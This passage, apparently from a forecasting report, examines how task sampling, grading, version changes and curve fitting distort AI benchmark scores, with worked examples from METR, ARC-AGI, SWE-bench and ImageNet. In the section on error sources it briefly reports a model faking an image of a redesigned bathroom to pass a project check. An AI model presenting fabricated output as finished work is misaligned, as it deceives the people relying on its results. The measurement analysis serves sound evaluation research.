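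That leaves the choice of population as the most likely main cause, and other benchmark builders choose different populations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they cover chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, among others, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on GDPx. A forecaster who wants to know what share of valuable work AI can do has to decide whose work counts before any of these scores is useful.

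### Tasks that come with everything they need

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks that professionals wrote for the company Mercor. The tasks are based on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | experts write them | freelancers supply finished projects | experts write them and models help make them harder |
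| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | only what the task needs | only what the task needs | many irrelevant ones as well |
| Grading | experts compare with a professional's work | experts compare with a professional's work | a model checks a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

APEX-Agents is only partly a natural sample, because its builders used models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how far this had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

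Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three benchmarks rise, but they don't think a high score would show that AI can do a whole job. In each benchmark the agent receives one written request, works alone and delivers once. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, search several systems for the right files, follow company policy and respond to criticism. APEX-Agents imitates some of this with duplicate files and half-finished projects, though nobody knows how realistic that clutter is. If models saturated these benchmarks, Brand and Burnham would expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

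A little arithmetic shows how much a score on self-contained tasks leaves open. Suppose such tasks make up a share c of a job and a model succeeds on a share s of them. Its success rate on the whole job must then lie between

cs and cs + (1 − c).

If a benchmark covers 60% of the work in a job (c) and a model succeeds on 70% of the sampled work (s), the model's success rate on the whole job is between 42% and 82%. It is 42% if the model fails all the work that the benchmark left out, and 82% if it can do all of it. The missing work seems likely to be at least as hard for the model as the sampled work, in which case the success rate is no higher than 70%. A benchmark that reports s without an estimate of c can't narrow this range any further.

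Epoch AI tried to include some of the missing work by testing models on its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held the work to the standards they would apply to a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. The marks include partial credit, so this doesn't mean that 65% of the work was fit to use.

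*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research group are far too few to estimate a success rate for office work in general, but the results suggest that a model can do well on separate tasks and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

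### Messy tasks and unfamiliar code

Kwa and colleagues at METR studied the same problem in software by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the resources available or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones.

However, performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that a clean benchmark can overstate what models can do today and still show roughly the right rate of progress. The evidence doesn't cover the messiest real work, because the suite included only tasks that could be scored automatically, which ruled out any that depend on, for example, a client changing their mind.

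On a small set of METR's internal code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

This matters whenever a benchmark describes its tasks by how long they take. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled outsider two hours. If the same ratios hold, someone who already knows the code would need only 7 to 24 minutes for them. A reader who mistook the two hours for a maintainer's time would greatly overrate the model as a replacement for that maintainer. Outsiders' times suit freelance projects better, because a freelancer often starts without much knowledge of the client's business.

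### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

METR (2026) checked whether the people who run the projects in SWE-bench Verified would accept, or "merge", a model's code when it passes the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. Five models had written them, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier and didn't tell the reviewers who had written each change.

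The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or change their minds, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their code than when tests did (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks and that maintainers would have accepted its code on a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

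Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many of its failures were less serious because the code now passed the tests and was rejected only for its quality. That progress would appear in a pass rate based on tests but barely in one based on maintainers' decisions.

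METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is from 2025.

Evidence on the trend is much weaker than evidence on the gap. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

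The tests can also be too strict. METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and the tests had rejected an acceptable change in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found that the tests for about 49 tasks, or 10% of SWE-bench Verified, required one particular implementation. The results are compatible, because the 95% confidence interval for one in 27 extends to 19%. At the scores METR studied, tests that accepted poor code had a larger effect than tests that rejected good code. As scores approach saturation, overly strict tests account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

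### The MIT study of text-based work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT group FutureTech, sampled work far more widely than any of these benchmarks. The researchers started with O*NET's list of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This is close to the reverse of adversarial filtering, since they selected tasks for which a model was likely to be useful.

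The researchers took 6,648 tasks from these and collected up to two written examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. Raters with experience of the work first judged whether the example was realistic, and the researchers dropped those that weren't. The raters then scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum standard without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

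Over all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The success rate for the same answers can therefore be 60% or 27%, depending only on the minimum score that counts as success.

The best models' success rate at the minimum standard, on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, rose steadily from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success on most of the tasks to reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. For work of an average worker's quality, they project 85% to 96%.

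The projection can be checked roughly in logits. Going from 60% to 70% in a year and a quarter is a gain of about 0.35 logits a year, and another four and a quarter years at that pace would give 91%. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in their data date from 2025, before most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, so the projection could also be too low.

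The study's title refers to how success depends on the length of a task. If models failed nearly all tasks above a certain length and that length kept increasing, workers would see AI go from useless to excellent at a task quite suddenly, like a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues found something closer to a rising tide, with success rates only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, and newer models better at short and long tasks alike. In METR's data, success falls about four times as steeply with length.

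Errors in the raters' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the type of task is a more likely reason, since METR's software problems have more definite solutions than most office work. The Remote Labor Index, which also covers many kinds of work, shows no decline with length either.

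In the study, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds more dramatic than it is. Success hardly depends on task length, so a small general improvement greatly increases the length that models can handle at that rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

The results by occupation show why the scores should not be read as the share of a job that AI can do. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The study left out purely physical tasks, so the 69% covers only the written side of a repairer's work.

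### Which errors raise a score and which lower it

A natural sample's score tends to overstate performance on the whole job when the builder has removed the parts that depend on other people or on unwritten knowledge. Choosing tasks because models are likely to help with them, as in the MIT study, also inflates the score. So does using a grader that misses faults a client or colleague would notice, and the METR reviews suggest that this alone can add more than 20 points.

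Replacing human graders with a model can make the last problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier agents' projects roughly matched that of human graders, about 3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much work they can do.

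A sample can also get easier as it ages. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Other errors make the score too low. An agent with a one-hour limit and the wrong software will fail projects it could otherwise finish, and an agent that can't revise its work may fail them too. The Remote Labor Index excludes writing, which also lowers the score. Tests taken from real software projects can reject good work because, as OpenAI points out, programmers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. In the MIT study, a 700-word limit may have made some answers worse, although 84% of all answers were under 600 words.

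Testers can fix many of the errors that lower a score, and on the Remote Labor Index they have already improved the time limits and tools. Adding the colleagues, clients and background knowledge that a self-contained task lacks is much harder. Scores on a naturally sampled benchmark are therefore more likely to understate models' ability when the benchmark is new and to overstate their ability to do the whole job as it nears saturation. Part of the rise in scores in between can come from the testers' improvements, and a forecaster should subtract that part before treating the rest as progress by the models.

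## Comparing scores across versions

A model that has nearly saturated one version of a benchmark often scores far lower on the next. For example, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the first version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, and 54.2% of the second, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 84.7% to 33.6%. The models were the same both times, so the difference lies in the tests. To track progress across both versions, a forecaster has to work out what changed and then convert one set of scores to the scale of the other.

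### Four causes of a drop

Scores may be lower on a later version simply because its builders chose harder items. Testing people on both versions can confirm this, since their results don't depend on what any model has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that an average ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds and an average ARC-AGI-2 task about 300. Harder items should also lower every model's score by roughly the same amount in logits, even where the drops in percentage points differ widely.

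If the builders selected items against current models, the models used for screening lose more than other models of the same ability. The extra loss is the gap on the new version between a screening model and a model that wasn't used for screening but had the same score on the old version. If both scored 80% on the old version, and on the new version the screening model scores 30% on a fresh run while the other scores 45%, screening accounts for about 15 points. Most of the other model's 35-point drop must have another cause. Several such pairs are better than one, because two models with equal totals can have different strengths.

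A model may have seen the old questions and their answers in its training data, which would make its old score too high rather than its new score too low. The best test for this is a set of new items from the same source, chosen and marked in the same way. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps collecting fresh software issues and runs every model in the same simple agent program with identical prompts. Fresh issues may be harder, though, so it helps to compare two models whose training data end at different times. Suppose model A's data end in January and model B's in June. If A does worse on issues from March than on issues from December, and B does equally well on both, memorisation is a better explanation than difficulty.

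Changes in grading or answer format can lower a score even when the questions stay the same. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with MMLU's four options and 64% with MMLU-Pro's usual ten. Running the old questions in the new format, or marking the old answers by the new rules, isolates the effect.

New versions usually combine several of these changes. Reversing one change at a time gives a rough idea of how much each matters, but the separate effects may not add up to the total drop in score. For example, extra answer options lower a model's score more when the questions are also harder, because the model guesses more often.

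### The ImageNet replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set as similar as possible to ImageNet's validation images, but classifiers scored much lower on it. They took photographs from the same source, Flickr, and from about the same period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The researchers then picked 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

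Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a score is at most about 1 point either way, so chance can't explain the drop. No model was used to choose the images, and the format was the same.

Many people would have blamed overfitting. Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, which can raise scores on those images much as memorisation does. In that case the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less:

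new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The order of the models barely changed either. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, the slope was steeper, at 1.69. They point out that this test would not detect a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

A slope above 1 in percentage points is weaker evidence than it seems, because a harder test alone can produce one. If every model falls by one logit, a model at 80% drops to 60% and a model at 90% drops to 77%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 17, whether or not either model was overfitted. The slope is easier to interpret on a scale that accounts for the ceiling at 100%.

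Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder, and they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates to see how much the choice mattered:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

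All three sets excluded wrongly labelled images, yet accuracy varied by 14 points. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been very slightly easier, but it was not.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the accuracy drop to the small number of workers who judged each image. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency of 0.7 might reflect a true frequency of 0.6 or 0.8. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, so a high frequency there was often luck. ImageNet's images had already passed one selection, so their high frequencies were more often accurate. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore let in Flickr images that were worse than their frequencies suggested, a case of regression to the mean.

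Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you toss every coin ten times and discard any fair coin that lands tails, the remaining fair coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half of them will land heads on the next toss.

They also calculated the size of the error in a simple model. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(a, b) distribution in the candidate pool and a Beta(a + 1, b) distribution in the original set. If the new set is matched using n workers per image, a share n / (n + a + b) of it is distributed like the original set and the rest like the candidate pool. With a = b = 2, the share distributed like the pool is 29% with ten workers and still 9% with forty.

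Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 workers judge each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder by this measure. After reweighting the new images to match and correcting for the remaining noise, they reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. Overfitting could explain some of the remaining drop, as could differences between workers or in how people judged images several years apart. The slope fell from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The apparent advantage of newer models on the new test has therefore gone, though there is still no sign that they lost more than older ones.

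The same thing can happen when builders try to keep a language-model benchmark equally difficult across versions. If they match new questions to old ones by how many of five models solved each, they are also matching on a noisy count.

### ARC-AGI from version 1 to version 3

The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced ARC-AGI twice as models caught up with it. Each time, it aimed for a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

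| Version | What the test taker does | Early scores | Recent high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | about 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | the same, with rules that need several steps | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 91.25% (winner of the 2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.1% to 0.5% (four leading models) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), in different test setups |

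François Chollet designed the first version to defeat memorisation. Each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, too few for a model to learn the rule by ordinary statistical training. The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models without step-by-step reasoning did poorly for years. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training (adjusting the model on the examples in each task), and reasoning models then scored much higher.

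ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. Its builders tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve them. People took ten times as long as on the earlier version, which shows that the new tasks are harder, as intended. At least part of the drop in scores between the versions is therefore due to harder tasks.

Familiarity with the old tasks may explain some of it too. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had less need to adapt to new ones. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not whether that material included the private test tasks or how many points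 it added to the score. On ARC-AGI-1, eight systems scored 5 to 38 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes this gap to the semi-private tasks being harder.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the second version's private tasks in the 2026 contest, less than two years after that version's release. Yi-Chia Chen placed first with 91.25%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open-weight model, four modest graphics processors and no internet access.

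ARC-AGI-3 differs from earlier versions in almost every respect. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses from a few actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Game developers built the environments and tested them on people and on programs that act at random. For each environment, at least two of ten people had to complete it on first sight. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones to reduce the benefit of training on the public set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Even two scores on the same version may therefore not be comparable.

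The grading changed as well. An agent's score for a level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

where the human figure comes from a fairly efficient player. An agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The test stops an agent that uses about five times the human number, so an agent could finish everything and still score only about 4%. The 0.5% at release therefore can't be read as the share of games solved, and it shouldn't be compared with 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 as if both measured the same thing.

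Squaring also makes later progress look more abrupt. If an agent completed every level with the same efficiency, a rise in score from 8% to 63% would mean its efficiency had gone from 28% of the human's to 79%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about as much between July and September 2026, but real agents also fail to finish some levels, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The software around the model affects scores even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings for GPT-5.6, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condensed long conversations. The foundation now reports results with and without such features. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% in the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same reasoning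 effort, it scores 98.6% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning between moves. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and 100% in the two setups by December.

A trend for ARC-AGI-3 should therefore use one setup throughout. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% in December. Mixing adapter results into that series would make the effect of a software setting look like nine months of research progress. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, so forecasters will soon have to compare scores across another version change.

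### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a successor to SWE-bench Verified that emphasizes long tasks. In the second half of 2025, the best score was about 75% on Verified and 23.3% on Pro's 731 public tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 13.5% on those public tasks.

Longer tasks are the most obvious reason for the gap, since few of Verified's tasks would take a developer more than an hour. Memorisation probably contributed too. Verified's tasks come from old, public fixes to well-known projects, and OpenAI's audit found a sign of memorisation in GPT-5.2.

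Broken tasks can't explain most of the gap between Verified and Pro scores. Even if all of the roughly 30% of Pro's tasks that OpenAI considers broken were impossible, and Verified had no faults, a model that scores 75% on Verified would still score about 52% on Pro if the other tasks were as hard as Verified's. That is more than twice the actual score. To separate difficulty from memorisation, someone would have to run the same models in the same agent program on fresh tasks that match the lengths of those in each benchmark.

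Progress also looks much faster on Pro than on Verified. Scores on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 logits, while scores on Pro rose from about 23% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 logits. The periods don't coincide exactly, and Verified's faulty tasks were holding scores down near the top. Still, a chart that switched from Verified to Pro when Pro came out would start at 75%, fall to 23% and end at 80%, which would suggest that models had hardly improved.

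### How to link two versions

Linking uses anchor models, which have taken both versions, to convert scores from one to the other. First choose a scale g, such as logits. Then convert every anchor model's two scores to that scale and fit a straight line:

g(new) = α + β g(old).

The intercept α mostly reflects how much harder the new version is. The slope β is how much a model's score on the new version changes for each unit of change on the old one. If β = 1, the gaps between models are the same on both versions. If β = 1.2, the gaps are 20% larger on the new version, and so is the measured progress from one year to the next.

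For example, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 36 percentage points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 51 points lower. In logits, the drops were 2.1 and 2.4, which are much closer to each other. This suggests that a common shift in logits is a fair first approximation. The line through the two models' logit scores has a slope of about 1.6, but a line always fits two points exactly, so these data cannot show how far off that slope might be.

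Recht and colleagues offer a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose every item has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. Suppose also that the difficulties in each version follow a normal distribution. If g is the probit, a scale based on the normal curve that closely resembles the logit, the two versions are linked by a line with slope

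β = √(1 + σ²old) / √(1 + σ²new),

where σ is the spread of the difficulties. A version that is harder but has the same spread gives β = 1. If the items in the new version are more alike, the slope is steeper, because a small gain in skill brings many items within reach at once. Halving σ from 2 to 1 gives a slope of 1.58. A builder who throws out the easy items and adds no harder ones will therefore tend to produce a steeper link.

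Recht and colleagues present this only as a plausible mechanism. It also assumes that each item is equally difficult for every model, and adversarial filtering violates that assumption. If there are enough other anchor models, it is safer to fit the line without the screening models and then measure how far they fall below it.

### Costa's audit

In August 2026, Costa used this method in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* to check two transitions between benchmarks that forecasters rely on. One was between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements. Seven models had results on both versions, and the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Dropping one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

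At a slope of 1.206, a doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1, and three doublings, a factor of 8, correspond to a factor of about 12. If a forecaster continues the old series with new measurements, some of the apparent acceleration will come from the change of version.

The second transition, from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, included six models. The slope was 0.976 in logits (interval 0.793 to 1.159), 1.043 on the probit scale, 1.312 in percentage points and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. MMLU-Pro therefore appears to preserve the gaps between these models in logits but widen them by nearly a third in percentage points.

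The logit slope and the percentage-point slope can both be accurate over a limited range. If a model with 70% on MMLU gets 45% on MMLU-Pro, both slopes predict that a model with 80% on MMLU will get 58%. For a model with 90%, the logit slope predicts 75% and the percentage-point slope predicts 71%, and the gap widens as MMLU scores approach 100%. The logit scale is the better default because it can't predict a score above 100%, but Costa warns that this doesn't make it the only correct scale. Random guessing also produces different scores on the two tests, which ordinary logits don't account for.

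Six models are too few to establish that the true slope is 1, even with an estimate of 0.976. Costa calculated that each of the two comparisons had at least an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure with the same reliability would take about 31 anchor models for METR's versions and 23 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

Those numbers assume that additional anchors would be as closely bunched as the existing ones. The standard error of the slope is

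(scatter around the line) / ( (spread of old scores) × √(n − 1) ),

with n anchor models. Doubling the spread of the anchors' old scores reduces the error as much as roughly quadrupling their number. Ten models ranging from weak to strong can be worth more than thirty recent ones with nearly equal scores. They should all score well away from the floor and saturation on both versions.

Costa's fitting method treats the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores normally makes a slope look flatter than it is, so the slope between METR's versions could be even steeper than Costa estimates. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so Costa treats that comparison as a test of how much the choice of scale matters and doesn't claim that the two exams measure the same ability.

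### When too few models took both versions

Scores on different versions of a benchmark should be linked through models tested on both, never joined end to end. The winners of the ARC Prize contests scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, so a chart joining those scores shows a large drop in a year when the field was advancing quickly. Shifting the new series up by a fixed number of percentage points to make one model's scores match can produce impossible results. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2, and adding 36 points to the 2026 winner's 91.25% gives 127%. Adding GPT-5.2 Pro's difference in logits, 2.1, gives about 99%, which is possible, but this estimate depends on a single anchor model and an assumed slope of 1.

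When there are too few anchors, the best remedy is to run more models. Open-weight models remain available after newer ones replace them, so a forecaster can test several generations on the new version with the same prompts and tools. Closed models are less dependable as anchors because developers withdraw them. Benchmark builders can help by testing a varied set of models on both versions before retiring the old one.

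Benchmark developers can also keep some old items in the new version. Scores on those items then link the two versions, even for models that never took the rest of the old test. This works only if the grading stays the same and the shared items are private enough that newer models haven't memorised them.

If neither is possible and there are only a few anchors, the forecaster can reasonably assume a slope of 1 in logits and estimate only the shift, using the average difference between the anchors' scores. The forecaster should repeat the calculation with slopes of 0.75 and 1.25, since Costa's results suggest that scores from six or seven models aren't enough to reliably rule out slopes that far from 1. A gain of 2 logits on the old version would then correspond to a gain of between 1.5 and 2.5 on the new one. If the forecast date changes by years within that range, the link between the versions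 is too weak to support the forecast.

Without anchors, a third benchmark that both groups of models were tested on can sometimes link the two versions, as in the common ability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted across many benchmarks. Otherwise the two versions must stay separate series, and a forecast for the new version should use only its own scores, even if that leaves just a few months of data.

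## Fitting a trend and extrapolating it

Most forecasters with only a few months of scores would draw a straight line through them and extend it. The choice of benchmark items affects how far that line is from later scores, even if every score is accurate and models improve at a steady rate.

### The same progress on two sets of items

Suppose the ability of the best model rises by exactly one logit a year, starting from 0. A builder makes a wide set from equal numbers of items with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 logits, and a filtered set by keeping only the items at 2 and 4. The chance of solving an item is σ(ability − difficulty). In year 0 the model therefore solves 11.9% of the items at difficulty 2 and 1.8% of those at difficulty 4, which gives it 6.9% on the filtered set. The other scores follow in the same way:

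| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4, predicted by a line through years 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide set | 50% | 60% | 70% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| Filtered set | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 43% |

The line is nearly right for the wide set and 26 points too low for the filtered one. Scores on the filtered set start on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where one more logit of ability adds 9 points, and climb to the steep middle, where it adds 19. A forecaster who began in year 3 and fitted a line to the filtered scores for years 3 and 4 would instead overestimate, predicting 107% in year 6, when the model would score 93%.

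The example assumes that each item is equally hard for every model, that the filter picks items by their true difficulty, and that there are no sampling errors, lucky guesses or wrong answer keys. It therefore leaves out regression to the mean. If the builder had published a 0% from the screening run as the year-0 score, the line would predict 63% for year 4, which is closer to 69%, but only because the inflated first step happens to offset the bend in the curve.

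Fitting the model's ability instead of its score removes the gap. A forecaster who knows the questions' difficulties can convert each score to a single ability. On the filtered set, 6.9% corresponds to an ability of 0 and 15.8% to an ability of 1, and the wide set's first two scores give the same two abilities. Extrapolating from either set therefore gives an ability of 4 in year 4, which corresponds to a score of 87% on the wide set and 69% on the filtered set.

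When a builder publishes only total scores, a forecaster can still take the logit of the total. A line through the first two logits predicts 83% for the wide set and 76% for the filtered one, which reduces the larger error from 26 points to 7. But the slopes no longer agree. The first year's progress is 0.40 logits on the wide set and 0.94 on the filtered one, because averaging over very easy and very hard items flattens the wide set's curve. A forecaster who compared these slopes would think models were improving more than twice as fast on the filtered set.

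In practice, analysts use item response theory to estimate item difficulties from many models' answers. If they overestimate every item's difficulty by one logit, they also overestimate every model's ability by one logit, and the slope of the trend doesn't change. Errors that differ between easy and hard items do change the slope.

### What happens when builders keep replacing the items

A filter applied once lowers the scores in a series and changes their raw slope, but a forecaster who knows the item difficulties can correct for both. Replacing the items each time models improve distorts the trend more. If the builder in the example made a new set every year from items 2 and 4 logits above the best model, the score would stay at 7% while ability rose by four logits. With a new set every two years, the scores would be 7%, 16%, 7%, 16% and 7%.

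A forecaster can still recover some of the trend from how long each set lasts. In the example, a set reaches 50% three years after its release. If a later set took only a year and a half, either models had begun to improve twice as fast or the builder had filtered less strictly. The forecaster could find out which by testing anchor models on both sets and applying the linking method described under "Comparing scores across versions".

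### METR's time horizon

METR's method resembles the fit with known difficulties, except that the difficulty of a task is the time people need for it. Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success as

p = σ( β(log h − log t) ),

where t is the time a skilled person takes, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is 50%. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

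The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks taking from a minute to 30 hours, 7 were eight-hour machine-learning research problems, and 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. People made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and Kwa and colleagues estimated the times of 21 tasks themselves. Each model tried each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years.

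Because difficulty is measured by human time, a builder could in principle drop all the shortest tasks without lowering h. Dropping the tasks that a model solves would lower it, because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a filter removed the tasks GPT-5 always solved, and GPT-5 solved the mixed ones half the time, its success rate on tasks of this length would fall from 50% to 25%. If its odds of success fell by the same factor at every length, its estimated horizon would drop to about 38 minutes (with β at 0.86). Later models would lose less, so the trend would look too steep.

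That variation is also why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the level. On a logarithmic scale, a sample of tasks that is unusually hard for all models lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, that would be only 3.3 doublings, which at 207 days per doubling would shift a forecast date by less than two years.

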